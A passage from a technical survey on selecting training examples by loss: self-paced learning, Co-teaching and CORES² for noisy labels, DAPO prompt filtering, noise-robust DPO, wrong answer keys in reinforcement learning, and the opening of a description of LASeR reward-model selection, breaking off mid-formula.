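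A loss below λ means that the learner gives the label a probability above e^(−λ), which is 0.61 at λ = 0.5. On yes/no questions, until λ passes 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), the rule therefore admits only labels that the learner already favours, so all the feedback confirms the learner's answers, whether or not they are right.

The formula can also be written without the weights. With the best choice of vᵢ, an example contributes Lᵢ − λ if its loss is below λ and 0 otherwise, which equals min(Lᵢ, λ) − λ. Since λ is constant within a round, the method minimises the sum of min(Lᵢ, λ), the ordinary loss capped at λ for each example. At λ = 1, the five examples add up to 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.9 + 1 + 1 = 3.4. If the last loss rose from 3.0 to 5.0, the sum would still be 3.4, so that example does not influence the model.

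*What Objective Does Self-paced Learning Indeed Optimize?* (Meng, Zhao and Jiang, 2015) proved that the alternating steps amount to a standard procedure for minimising this capped loss. *On Convergence Property of Implicit Self-paced Objective* (Ma, Liu and Meng, 2017) showed that, under mild conditions, the procedure converges to a point where the capped loss has zero slope. The cap explains why self-paced learning is robust to outliers, since an absurd label with an enormous loss has no influence on the model. But the cap also removes the influence of a correction that the model strongly disagrees with. If the French pupil gives "j'ai vingt ans" a probability of only 0.05, her loss on it is 3.0, and at λ = 1 the tutor's correction has no effect.

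Some versions replace the sharp cut-off with a sliding weight. In the linear version, an example with loss below the threshold λ has weight 1 − Lᵢ/λ, so at λ = 2 the five weights are 0.95, 0.80, 0.55, 0.10 and 0. Even among the selected examples, those that agree more with the learner therefore get more weight. Other well-known methods, AdaBoost and focal loss, do the opposite and give more weight to the examples that the current model gets most wrong, as Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Foundation for Robust Machine Learning based on Bias-Variance Trade-off*.

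### Why the threshold has to keep rising

Kumar and colleagues started with a threshold that admitted more than half the examples and raised it by 30% each round until it admitted all of them. If λ started at 0.5, it would pass 3.0 after seven increases, so even the last example in the table would enter if its loss stayed the same. The final round is ordinary training on the full data, so self-paced learning has the same mathematical guarantee as the ordinary algorithm. The early selection affects only the starting point of that round.

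If λ stopped at 1, the example with a loss of 3.0 could enter only if training on the others brought its loss below 1. This may well happen when an example is difficult but consistent with the rest, just as a pupil who has mastered short sentences will find long ones less surprising. It is much less likely when the example contradicts something the learner believes and the selected examples keep confirming that belief, because the learner then grows more confident and its loss on the correction may even rise. A fixed threshold can therefore recover hard examples while permanently excluding the corrections the learner most needs.

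Even with a rising loss threshold, the learner can keep selecting similar examples for many rounds. Jiang, Meng and colleagues (2014), in *Self-Paced Learning with Diversity*, trained a detector to find videos of birthday parties. It began with an indoor party and kept choosing more indoor parties, because training on the first had lowered its loss on others like it. To prevent this, they divide the examples into groups, by clustering if necessary, and add a reward for spreading the selection across them. The reward is a constant γ times the sum, over groups, of the square root of the number of examples selected from each group, so selecting one example from each of four groups earns 4γ, compared with 2γ for selecting four from the same group.

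With this term, the threshold depends on an example's rank i within its group, counting from the lowest loss:

λ + γ/(√i + √(i − 1)).

Suppose the first three examples in the table are indoor parties and the last two are outdoor parties, and that λ and γ both equal 1. The threshold is 2 for the easiest example in each group, 1.41 for the second and 1.32 for the third. All three indoor parties are selected, as before, but so is the outdoor party with a loss of 1.8, which would otherwise be selected only once λ passed 1.8.

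On a collection of about 32,000 internet videos, the average precision score over ten runs was 9.8 out of 100 with the diversity term, 8.6 with plain self-paced learning, and 8.3 when training on all the examples at once. On actions in Hollywood films, the scores were 66.7, 63.7 and 58.2, in the same order. The diversity term gives examples from each group a chance of being selected, but it can't check their labels. When λ is zero, only diversity counts, and the rule can pick outliers, such as a video of a bear climbing a rock among examples of the sport of rock climbing. The rule also picks the lowest-loss example within each group, so if the learner is wrong about a whole group, the first example selected from it will be the one that contradicts the learner least.

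### When does the order help?

Wang, Chen and Zhu (2020), in *A Survey on Curriculum Learning*, say that a curriculum helps, "but not always". They identify two motives for using one: to guide the learner towards a better solution when the full task is too hard to start with, and to keep noisy data from doing harm.

In the largest test of these claims, *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) trained more than 25,000 image classifiers with 180 schedules for enlarging the training set. Under each schedule, they added images from easy to hard, from hard to easy, or in random order. With clean labels and the usual training time, no ordering was significantly better than ordinary training, and random order did as well as the others. Starting with easy images helped when they cut training from 17,600 steps to 1,760 or 352.

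Training on easy examples first helped by a large margin when 20% to 80% of the labels were randomly shuffled. But at 20% and 60% noise, the best schedules in effect never used the mislabelled images. These schedules break the rule that every example's weight must reach 1, so they give up the safeguard of eventually using every example. Stopping the threshold from rising excludes label errors, but also examples that would correct the learner. Randomly shuffled labels are the most favourable case for stopping, because they rarely form a pattern that the learner could pick up. Research on small-loss selection examines whether a low loss can also identify correct labels when the errors follow a pattern.

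These results bear only indirectly on selection by the learner's own loss, because Wu and colleagues fixed the difficulty scores before training. They scored each image by how reliably other models, trained on data that did not include it, predicted its label, so the scores reflect those models' performance more than the learner's. The learner's loss ranked images in much the same way for most of training, but for one type of network it no longer did by the 180th pass through the data. The researchers suspect that the network had memorised the images by then, which would drive its loss close to zero on all of them.

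Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *UASPL*, followed the examples that self-paced learning selected in its first round and measured the relative change in the learner's loss on them in each later round. On several data sets the losses fluctuated, and in some rounds they rose, whereas the losses on reliably easy examples should stay stable or keep falling. The researchers conclude that a low loss in the first round does not identify examples that will be easy throughout training.

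However, the measure exaggerates small changes. A loss that rises from 0.01 to 0.02 has doubled, but the learner's probability for the label has only fallen from 99% to 98%. Losses should also rise somewhat once the model has to fit harder examples too. The result is therefore good evidence that a selector should not treat an early ranking as permanent, but it only weakly suggests that the examples chosen first were bad.

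The paper's own method, UASPL, adds the learner's uncertainty to the loss. It starts with examples where the learner's prediction matches the label and is certain, followed by those where it matches but is uncertain, then those where it differs and is uncertain, and finally those where a confident learner contradicts its supervisor's label. Averaged over 25 data sets, its accuracy was 82.9%, compared with 81.4% for plain self-paced learning and 79.9% for training on everything at once. The version with linear weights reached 82.6% without using uncertainty, so most of the gain did not depend on it.

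Training on easy examples first makes sense when the labels are poor. In *Leveraging Self-Paced Learning for Software Vulnerability Detection*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied self-paced learning to code that people or programs had labelled as vulnerable or safe. One standard data set contained nine functions labelled vulnerable whose supposed fix had changed nothing. Their difficulty score starts from the learner's confidence and adjusts it according to whether the prediction matches the label. For a yes/no label, this works out to 1 − p, where p is the probability the learner gives to the label, so the score equals the size of the push on the logit. The selector therefore puts off the examples that would change the learner most. Adding the selector raised F1, which combines precision and recall, by 2.4%, 3.6% and 2.0% on three data sets.

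### Choosing prompts by pass rate

Reinforcement learning of language models uses a similar selection. The model writes several answers to a prompt, such as a mathematics problem, and a program compares them with an answer key. The pass rate p is the share that match. Like the loss, it measures agreement between the learner and a supervisor, but selectors use it to favour prompts with intermediate pass rates over easy ones. Bengio and colleagues had already suggested that a learner should concentrate on examples near the frontier of its abilities, neither too easy nor too hard.

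The gradient of the average reward explains this preference. Suppose a single logit determines the probability p that the policy solves a prompt. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is p, and its gradient with respect to the logit is p(1 − p). Training on the correct answer with a log loss would give a different gradient.

| Pass rate | Push from training on the correct answer | Push from rewards |
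|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A policy trained only on rewards has to produce a correct answer before it can learn from one, so it gets almost no training signal from prompts it nearly always fails.

*DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and several universities, uses this fact to filter prompts. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt. To score each answer, the system subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which changes the push from p(1 − p) to its square root. If one answer in 16 is right, that answer scores 3.87 and each wrong answer scores −0.26. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every score is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. DAPO drops such prompts and keeps sampling others until the batch is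 full.

The stated reason for the filter is that prompts the policy always solves become more common as training proceeds, so each batch contains fewer useful prompts. Adding the filter raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50, the largest single gain among the system's changes. But the comparison doesn't test the two halves of the filter separately, so the gain may have come mostly from dropping the solved prompts.

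Dropping a prompt that the policy always fails doesn't change the current update, because the prompt contributed nothing to it. But the prompt may never return. Self-paced learning raises its threshold until it admits a hard example, which then has a strong effect on the learner. In DAPO, a failed prompt can return only if the policy answers it correctly on a later attempt, perhaps because training on other prompts has made the policy more capable.

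With 16 attempts, bad luck alone can exclude a prompt. A policy that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 44% chance (0.95¹⁶) of failing all 16 attempts. At a pass rate of 1%, the chance is 85%. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that DAPO's fixed number of attempts therefore biases training towards problems of medium difficulty and may limit progress on problems at the edge of the policy's abilities. It proposes making more attempts at the harder prompts. With 64 attempts, the chance of failing every one falls to about 4% at a 5% pass rate, but is still more than half at a 1% pass rate.

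The experimental evidence that dropping failed prompts does harm is weaker than the argument. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that the filter held back further improvement after accuracy peaked at around step 75, and that the repeated sampling required more computation per step. Its explanation is that the filter can remove a prompt's correct answers and leave only the inferior ones, but DAPO's published rule keeps or drops the whole group of answers. The result also conflicts with DAPO's own gain of 8 points, and it does not isolate the effect of dropping failed prompts.

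*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps DAPO's filter but gives extra weight to rare correct answers on hard prompts. The extra weight has no effect on prompts with no correct answers.

Whether a developer should try to recover the prompts that the policy always fails depends on why it fails them. The problem may be too hard, or the answer key may be wrong. For DAPO's data, a language model rewrote some of the questions so that every answer would be a whole number, and a mistake in the rewriting could leave a question with the wrong answer key. DAPO's comparison doesn't show how many of the failed prompts are mislabelled, but simple arithmetic suggests that the mislabelled share should change during training.

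Suppose that 2% of 17,000 answer keys (340) are wrong, and that the policy never produces the answers they call for. If the policy fails every attempt at 5,000 prompts early in training, about 7% of those prompts have wrong keys. If it later fails every attempt at only 850, the share is 40%. Dropping the failed prompts would then remove mostly prompts with correct keys at the start, and a growing share with wrong keys as training continues. A developer could measure the real share by having people check the keys for a sample of the failed prompts. That check would miss wrong keys that match a mistake the policy sometimes makes. Those prompts have a pass rate above zero, so they stay in the batch and training rewards the mistake.

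## When does a low loss identify correct labels, and when does it discard corrections?

Small-loss selection trains only on the examples whose labels the learner currently fits best. It treats the rest as mislabelled for as long as their loss stays high and, unlike self-paced learning, never has to train on them. Researchers developed it for large data sets with cheap labels, such as those from crowdsourcing or web searches. Song, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, cite estimates that 8% to 38.5% of the labels in real data sets are wrong. A large neural network will eventually fit the wrong labels along with the right ones, so leaving out the wrong ones could help a great deal, but the rule has to find them using only the learner's disagreement with the labels.

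### Why random errors keep a high loss

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) compared networks trained on real data with networks trained on noise in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*. In one test, they trained a network for a single pass through the data, from 100 different random starts. On real data, it got many examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. On noise, the examples differed much less in how often the network got them right. The easy examples apparently share simple patterns that a network learns within the first pass.

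They also replaced 20% to 80% of the labels with random ones. Accuracy on validation images peaked before the network had fitted its training set, then fell as the network memorised the random labels.

Gradients may explain why a network fits correct labels before random wrong ones. Two photographs of cats, both labelled "cat", produce similar gradients, so their updates to the network add up. When cats have random wrong labels, the gradients favour many different answers and don't reinforce one another. To lower its loss on one mislabelled cat, the network has to use details specific to that photograph, which takes longer.

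Suppose a ten-class data set has 1,000 photographs of cats, and 40% of them are mislabelled at random. Then 600 are labelled "cat" and about 44 have each of the other nine labels. A network that has learned only what the cats have in common minimises its average loss by giving "cat" a probability of 0.60 and each other label 0.044. Its loss is 0.51 on the right labels and 3.1 on the wrong ones, so a selector that keeps the 600 lowest losses keeps exactly the right labels. If training continues until the network has memorised every label, all the losses approach zero and ranking them no longer separates right labels from wrong ones.

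The argument assumes that the right labels form a pattern and the wrong ones do not. Either assumption can fail.

### How Co-teaching selects examples

Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, built the best-known algorithm of this kind. It trains two networks with the same architecture but different random starts. For each batch of 128 images:

1. Each network computes its loss on every image in the batch.
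2. Each network selects the share R of the images on which its loss is lowest.
3. The networks exchange selections, and each makes its update on the images that the other one selected.

The share R falls during training. After T passes through the data, R is 1 − τ × min(T/10, 1), where τ is the proportion of wrong labels, which the experimenters assumed they knew. With 45% of the labels wrong, R is 78% after the fifth pass and 55% from the tenth onwards. Keeping most images at the start does little harm, because the networks have not yet begun to memorise.

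The researchers corrupted the labels of clean data sets in two ways. Symmetric noise replaces a label with any of the others, with equal probability. Pair noise always replaces it with the same neighbouring class, as an annotator might confuse one breed of dog with another. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

| Wrong labels | No selection | One network selecting for itself | Co-teaching |
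|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, symmetric | 76.3% | 80.8% | 82.3% |
| 50%, symmetric | 48.9% | 71.1% | 74.0% |
| 45%, pair | 49.5% | 58.1% | 72.6% |

Small-loss selection recovers much of the accuracy lost to random label errors. The gains were smaller on CIFAR-100, where accuracy with 45% pair noise was 32.0% without selection, 31.6% with selection by a single network and 34.8% with Co-teaching.

The results also depend heavily on how many images the selector drops. On handwritten digits with 45% pair noise, dropping 45% of the images gave an accuracy of 87.6%. Dropping 56% raised it to 97.9%, presumably because the stricter cut removed mislabeled images that the looser one had kept, but dropping 68% lowered it to 69.5%. A developer who doesn't know the true noise rate could easily drop too many.

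### Why one network is not enough

A network that selects its own training examples tends to make its early mistakes permanent. Suppose it selects a mislabelled photograph on which its loss is 0.9. Training on the photograph lowers that loss to, say, 0.4, so the network is more likely to select it again. If the network rejects a correctly labelled photograph, it doesn't lower the loss on that photograph by training on it.

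This is why Co-teaching uses two networks. Han and colleagues compare them to students who miss errors in their own exam papers but can find them in a classmate's. If the first network wrongly selects a photograph, the second trains on it. The second network had a different random start, so it may still have a high loss on that photograph and leave it out of its own selection. In the table, the exchange adds 14 percentage points under pair noise, where errors are hard to spot, and at most 3 under symmetric noise.

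The exchange helps only while the networks make different mistakes. Yu, Han and colleagues (2019) found in *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?* that the two networks' predictions grew steadily more similar during Co-teaching. Once the networks agree, exchanging selections has the same effect as each network choosing its own training data. Supervisors whose errors are correlated with the learner's create the same problem.

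Their remedy, Co-teaching+, first discards every image on which the two networks make the same prediction. Each network then selects the low-loss images from the rest, and they exchange selections as before. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, combining the two steps worked better than using either alone under 50% symmetric noise. Training on every image where the networks disagreed gave an accuracy of 22.6%, Co-teaching, which selects only by loss, gave 37.1%, and Co-teaching+ gave 41.2%. Under 45% pair noise, though, Co-teaching+ scored 26.5%, slightly below Co-teaching's 27.4% and barely above the 26.1% of a network trained without selection.

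Gui, Wang and Tian later compared Co-teaching+ with Co-teaching on CIFAR-100 in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion* (2021). Co-teaching+ did worse under all eight combinations of noise type and rate that they tested. Disagreement between two networks can slow the build-up of errors, but discarding every example they agree on removes many useful ones.

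### What the noise has to look like

Gui and colleagues also proved when the small-loss rule works. They describe the noise by a table whose entry Tᵢⱼ is the probability that an item of true class i receives the label j. The theorem requires each diagonal entry Tᵢᵢ to be larger than every other entry in its row and its column. In plain words:

- An item must be more likely to receive its right label than any particular wrong one.
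- A label must be more likely to go to an item that it fits than to an item of any other class.

If the condition holds, the network that minimises the expected log loss on the noisy data has a lower loss on any correctly labelled example than on any incorrectly labelled example with the same label. This is because the network gives each label j the probability Tᵢⱼ that annotators use it for an item of class i, so the loss on that item with label j is −ln Tᵢⱼ. Among items labelled j, the loss is lowest for the class with the largest entry in column j, which the condition ensures is class j.

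Here are two invented noise tables for photographs of cats, dogs and foxes. The first satisfies the condition and the second breaks it.

| True animal | First table: "cat" | "dog" | "fox" | Second table: "cat" | "dog" | "fox" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Dog | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Fox | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

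In the first table, among the photographs labelled "fox", the loss is 0.11 on foxes, 0.80 on dogs and 1.20 on cats, so the correct labels have the lowest loss. In the second table, each animal's most common label is still the correct one, so the network still classifies every photograph correctly. But annotators label 45% of dogs "fox" and only 40% of foxes "fox", so the loss on that label is 0.80 for dogs and 0.92 for foxes. With 100 photographs of each animal, 90 are labelled "fox". A selector that keeps the half with the lowest loss keeps the 45 mislabelled dogs and none of the foxes, even though the network classifies both animals correctly.

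#### Comparing losses within a class

The theorem compares only examples with the same label. Losses on different labels are not comparable, even when the condition holds. In the first table, for example, a correctly labelled cat has a loss of 0.92, while a dog mislabelled "fox" has a loss of 0.80.

With 100 photographs of each animal, 180 of the 300 labels are correct. A selector that ranks all 300 photographs together and keeps the 180 with the lowest losses takes 90 correctly labelled foxes, 50 correctly labelled dogs and 40 dogs labelled "fox". It keeps no cats. If the selector instead ranks the photographs separately for each label, and keeps as many as that label has correct examples, all 180 of its choices are correct.

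Gui and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by corrupting only some classes, for example by labelling 40% of the trucks as cars and 40% of the deer as horses. They ranked images by their average loss over many passes, because the loss in a single pass fluctuates. When they ranked all the images together, 92.0% of the selected labels were right, and ranking within each label raised this to 95.0%. Under uniform noise, where all classes have the same error rate, ranking within each label made almost no difference, as the theory predicts.

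#### How much room there is for error

A real network has limited data and only approximates the ideal one. Gui and colleagues proved that it still ranks two examples in the same order as the ideal network if its probabilities are off by less than half the difference between the two entries of the noise table. This margin depends much more on the type of noise than on the amount.

| Noise, with ten classes | Ideal loss on right labels | Ideal loss on wrong labels | Permitted error in the probabilities |
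|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, symmetric | 0.69 | 2.89 | 0.22 |
| 45%, pair | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

Under pair noise, small errors in the network's probabilities are enough to make the losses of right and wrong labels overlap. On CIFAR-10, 92% of the labels that Co-teaching selected were right under 50% uniform noise, but only 81% were right under pair noise, even at the lower rate of 40%. When Gui and colleagues raised the pair noise to 50% and 60%, which breaks the condition, they found wrong labels with lower losses than right ones.

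### Systematic noise

The theorem assumes that the chance of an error depends only on an item's true class. But human annotators produce systematic noise, making more mistakes on some items, such as blurred or ambiguous photographs, than on others of the same class.

Berthon, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible*, explain how the small-loss rule behaves when some regions of the data have more wrong labels than others. Where the labels are mostly right, the network learns quickly and its losses are low. Where many are wrong, its losses are higher, even on correctly labelled examples. A selector that compares losses across the regions therefore takes most of its examples from the cleaner one.

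They demonstrated this with points arranged in three concentric circles, one for each class. On average 40% of the labels were wrong, but errors were common towards the top and rare towards the bottom. After ten passes, the half of the points with the lowest loss came mostly from the bottom. Almost all of those labels may be right, so the selection scores well on label precision, the usual measure. But the network then trains on a different distribution of inputs from the one it will meet in use, and it learns least about the top, where it most needs correction.

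The result can be worse if annotators make the same mistake on similar inputs. Suppose they label 70% of blurred wolves as dogs. A network can learn this pattern as early as any other. Its loss is then 0.36 on the wrong label and 1.20 on the right one, so the selector keeps the errors and discards the corrections. A second network doesn't help, because it learns the same pattern from the same labels.

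Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise*, compared several methods on CIFAR-10 with artificial systematic noise.

| Share of labels that are wrong | No selection | Co-teaching | Co-teaching+ | CORES² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 87.2% | 88.7% | 89.0% | 89.5% |
| 40% | 75.2% | 69.5% | 69.2% | 82.8% |
| 60% | 44.6% | 34.6% | 33.3% | 79.7% |

Co-teaching did worse than training on all the labels at 40% and 60% noise. On CIFAR-100 it did worse at every noise rate, reaching 7.1% accuracy at 60% noise compared with 25.3% for training on all the labels.

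These tests are harsh, because 60% noise is well above the range that Song and colleagues cite for real data. Xia, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels*, found a milder effect with a different network. On CIFAR-10 with 40% of labels wrong, Co-teaching reached 78.0% accuracy under symmetric noise, 73.3% under systematic noise and 72.8% under pair noise. On Clothing1M, a million photographs of clothes with real labelling errors, Cheng and colleagues report 68.9% without selection and 69.2% with Co-teaching, so the small-loss rule did no harm there but helped very little.

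#### What a guarantee requires

CORES², the method Cheng and colleagues propose, keeps a label if the network's loss on it is below the average of the losses it would have on all the possible labels for the same image. Each image therefore has its own threshold, so the selector doesn't compare losses on blurred photographs with losses on clear ones.

Suppose a network assigns three possible labels probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 for a clear photograph. The losses are 0.11, 3.00 and 3.00, with an average of 2.03, so only the first label has a below-average loss and passes. For a blurred photograph with probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, the losses are 0.80, 1.05 and 1.61. Their average is 1.15, so the first two labels pass. A selector with a single loss threshold of 0.5 would reject the blurred photograph whatever its label.

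The rule never drops a correct label if the network gives it a probability above 1/K, where K is the number of classes. Such a label has a loss below ln K, and the average loss over all K labels is always at least ln K. Some wrong labels can also pass, as the blurred photograph shows. To prevent this, CORES² adds a term to the training loss that rewards confident predictions. As the probabilities approach 0 and 1, only one label's loss stays below the average.

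Cheng and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a large enough network, the method separates right labels from wrong ones perfectly, without knowing the noise rate. The proof assumes that each image clearly belongs to one class and that, for every image, annotators are more likely to give the right label than any particular wrong one. The weight on the confidence term must also lie within a range that may be empty if the label noise on some images is extreme.

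The second assumption excludes the blurred wolves. If annotators usually call them dogs, nothing in the labels shows that the majority is wrong, and a rule that promotes confident predictions would reinforce the error. CORES² can therefore correct for uneven noise, but only if annotators are more likely to give each example its correct label than any particular wrong one. On Clothing1M, where nobody can guarantee this, it still reached 73.2%, about 4 points above the other two results.

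Training can still use an image after discarding its label. Cheng and colleagues then trained the network to make the same prediction for each rejected image and an altered copy of it, without using the label. At 60% systematic noise on CIFAR-100, this raised accuracy from 37.9% to 63.1%.

### Rare and hard examples

Even when every label is right, some examples keep a high loss because few others resemble them. Song and colleagues call the removal of correctly labelled examples "over-cleaning" and describe it as a long-standing fault of methods that filter training data. Over-cleaning can hurt performance because rare cases can be necessary for it. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) cites earlier work showing that a network must memorise some examples to reach high test accuracy.

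Xia and colleagues measured how often Co-teaching discards rare examples. They cut the number of training images for the digits 0 to 4 to 1% of the original, so that these made up about 1% of the data set, and then corrupted 10% of the labels. Only 0.09% of the examples that Co-teaching selected were from these rare classes, about a tenth of their share of the data set, even though the test set contained all ten digits in normal proportions.

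Their own method is designed to distinguish the two kinds of high-loss example. It averages each example's loss over several passes and subtracts a bonus, which is larger for examples the selector has rarely chosen, much as a bandit algorithm favors options it has rarely tried. Once the network trains on a neglected example, the loss should fall quickly if the example is rare but correct, and slowly if its label contradicts the patterns in the rest of the data. The method raised the rare classes' share of the selection from 0.09% to 0.60%, and its accuracy was nearly 30 percentage points above that of the other methods tested. On ordinary CIFAR-10, where all classes are equally common, the gain over Co-teaching was usually below 2 points.

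#### When high losses mark the examples that matter

Some methods reverse the small-loss rule. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) studies data in which the labels are right but a misleading shortcut fits most of them. In its coloured version of the handwritten digits, up to 99.5% of the images of each digit have that digit's usual colour. Colour is easier to learn than shape, so a network learns the colours first. Its loss soon drops to almost zero on images with the usual colour, but on the exceptions it rises at first and falls only later.

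Nam and colleagues connect this to Arpit and colleagues' finding that networks learn simple patterns first. But here the simple pattern is the mistake, and only the few images with a high loss can correct it. A small-loss selector would tend to discard those images first.

Their method trains two networks. A biased network uses a modified loss that multiplies each example's usual gradient by p^q, where p is the probability it gives to the label and q is a constant between 0 and 1. Examples that the network already fits therefore count for more, and its reliance on colour grows. The other network weights each example by

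biased network's loss / (biased network's loss + own loss).

If an oddly coloured seven has a loss of 3.0 in the biased network and 1.0 in the other, its weight is 0.75. A seven in the usual colour, with losses of 0.05 and 0.45, gets a weight of 0.10. When 99.5% of the training images had the usual colour for their digit, this weighting raised accuracy from 35.3% to 63.4% on a test set in which colour was unrelated to digit.

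The two approaches start from the same observation but treat high-loss examples in opposite ways. Co-teaching assumes that many labels are wrong and drops these examples, while Learning from Failure assumes that the labels are right and gives them more weight. If many labels were wrong, Learning from Failure would concentrate the training on the errors. A developer cannot tell from the losses alone which assumption holds, and so needs other evidence about the labels, such as a sample that people have checked.

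### Filtering preference pairs

Developers now apply similar rules to the preference pairs that train language models. A preference label has only two values, so a wrong label reverses the pair. All pairs start with the same DPO loss, so a filter can rank them by that loss only after some training. Alternatively, the filter can use the probabilities that the reference model gives to the two answers.

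*P²-DPO* (2026), a method for reducing hallucinations, takes the second approach. Its developers generated 5,733 preference pairs with the model itself. For each pair, they computed the log-probability that the reference model gives to the preferred answer minus the log-probability it gives to the rejected one. They kept the central 95% of pairs by this measure and also filtered out text with unusual perplexity. The cut removes both the pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin, which it has little to learn from, and the pairs whose labels contradict it most strongly, which are either its worst mistakes or errors in the labels. Because the percentage is fixed, the cut removes about the same number of pairs whether many labels are wrong or none are. The stated aim was to balance quality against the diversity and volume of the data, so the filter is better understood as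 a way to remove outliers than as a test for wrong labels.

*DharmaOCR* (2026) trains small models to read text from images. It filters out "excessively difficult" pairs, following an earlier method called Selective-DPO. These pairs may be difficult for either of the same two reasons.

Other methods try to use the suspicious pairs. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) describes PerpCorrect, which uses the difference in perplexity between the two answers to detect and correct wrong labels. *PLC-DPO* (2026) argues that filtering wastes pairs whose labels could be repaired. Its method measures how far the policy has moved towards the preferred answer, relative to the reference model and to the other pairs. Depending on the result, it reinforces the label, reverses it or neutralises the pair.

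Reversing labels favors feedback that confirms the policy even more than filtering does. It recovers a useful pair when the policy is right and the label is wrong. But when the policy is wrong, reversal turns a correction into an endorsement of the mistake, whereas filtering would only lose the correction.

An alternative is to correct for the noise without using the policy's opinion of individual pairs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for robust DPO, which assumes that annotators reverse each label with a known probability ε:

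L_robust = [(1 − ε) × L(label as given) − ε × L(label reversed)] / (1 − 2ε).

The table compares the approaches on a pair where the policy gives the labelled preference a probability of only 0.1, with ε = 0.2.

| Treatment of the pair | Size and direction of the push |
|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.90 towards the label |
| Dropping the pair | None |
| Reversing the label | 0.10 away from the label |
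| Robust DPO | 1.23 towards the label |

Robust DPO pushes harder than ordinary DPO so that, on average, its updates match those from clean labels. Suppose 20% of labels are reversed and the policy gives the truly better answer a probability of 0.1. A correct label then produces a push of 1.23 towards that answer, and a reversed label produces a push of 0.43 away from it. The average is a push of 0.90 towards the better answer, the same as a clean label would give. Corrections therefore keep their full strength on average, however much the policy disagrees with them.

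The drawback is that ε must be known and be the same for every pair. The formula breaks down at ε = 0.5, where the labels contain no information. The guide suggests that values between 0.05 and 0.2 cover most real annotation noise. PLC-DPO criticises such methods for applying one correction uniformly, which is a fair criticism when the noise is systematic. If annotators reverse 40% of the hard pairs and 5% of the easy ones, no single rate is right for both.

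### Wrong answer keys in reinforcement learning

When a program checks a policy's answers against a key, a wrong key can cause it to reward a wrong solution (a false positive) or give no reward for a right one (a false negative). *Rate or Fate?* (2026) distinguishes these two errors and examines whether learning collapses beyond some level of noise.

Suppose a checker makes random mistakes, accepting a share a of right answers and a share b of wrong ones. If the policy is right with probability p, its average reward is ap + b(1 − p), and the gradient with respect to the logit is (a − b)p(1 − p). With a = 0.8 and b = 0.1, the gradient is 70% as large as with a perfect checker, so learning is slower but still goes in the right direction. This suggests that learning reverses only if the checker accepts wrong answers more often than right ones.

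A wrong answer key marks the right answer to its problem as incorrect and the same wrong answer as correct on every attempt, so repeated attempts do not average the error out.

Several studies reported that improved algorithms could learn from wrong answer keys almost as well as from right ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, traced this result to training sets that were supposed to be 100% wrong but also contained correct keys. After re-verifying the data, they found that models trained only on wrong keys performed 8–10% worse on mathematics benchmarks than models trained on clean data. The algorithms designed to cope with noise did about as well as GRPO, the basic method they were meant to improve on.

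Zhu and Kang also tested real mistakes by human annotators, in a task where the model translates questions into database queries. Training on these errors gave 5–12% lower accuracy than training on clean data. Their results concern the training algorithms, not loss-based filters, but are relevant to both because a study that overstates how many labels are wrong will also overstate how well a method copes with wrong labels.

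## What happens when a reward model is chosen by the policy's own training loss?

Small-loss selection uses training loss to decide which labels to keep, and the same signal can help choose which reward model produces them. LASeR (Nguyen et al., NeurIPS 2025) does this for developers who have several reward models and don't know which one suits their task. It uses one model at a time and chooses it with guidance from the policy's training loss.

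### How LASeR works

In the main experiments the policy is Llama-3-8B, and the four reward models are Zephyr-7B-Alpha, Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, Eurus-7B-KTO and OLMo-7B-Instruct. Training repeats these steps:

1. The program takes a batch of 16 prompts and averages the policy's internal representations of them into one vector, c, called the context.
2. A bandit algorithm called LinUCB picks one reward model for the whole batch.
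3. The policy writes 30 answers to each prompt, and the chosen reward model scores them. The program draws ten pairs of answers per prompt and labels the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred.
4. The policy trains on these pairs with the DPO loss.
5. The program pays the bandit the negative of the policy's loss after the update, so a lower loss means higher pay.

LinUCB gives each reward model k the score

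c·θₖ + α√(c·Aₖ⁻¹c)

and picks the highest. The first term predicts the pay from the context, using weights θₖ fitted to earlier batches. The other term is a bonus for uncertainty. It depends on a matrix Aₖ that records the contexts in which the bandit has already tried model k, and it shrinks as they accumulate. The constant α sets how much the bandit explores. The program also rescales the pay, so that anything below the 20th percentile of past values counts as 0 and anything above the 80th counts as 1.

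For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the DPO loss is

L = −ln σ(m), with m = β[ln(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − ln(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻))].

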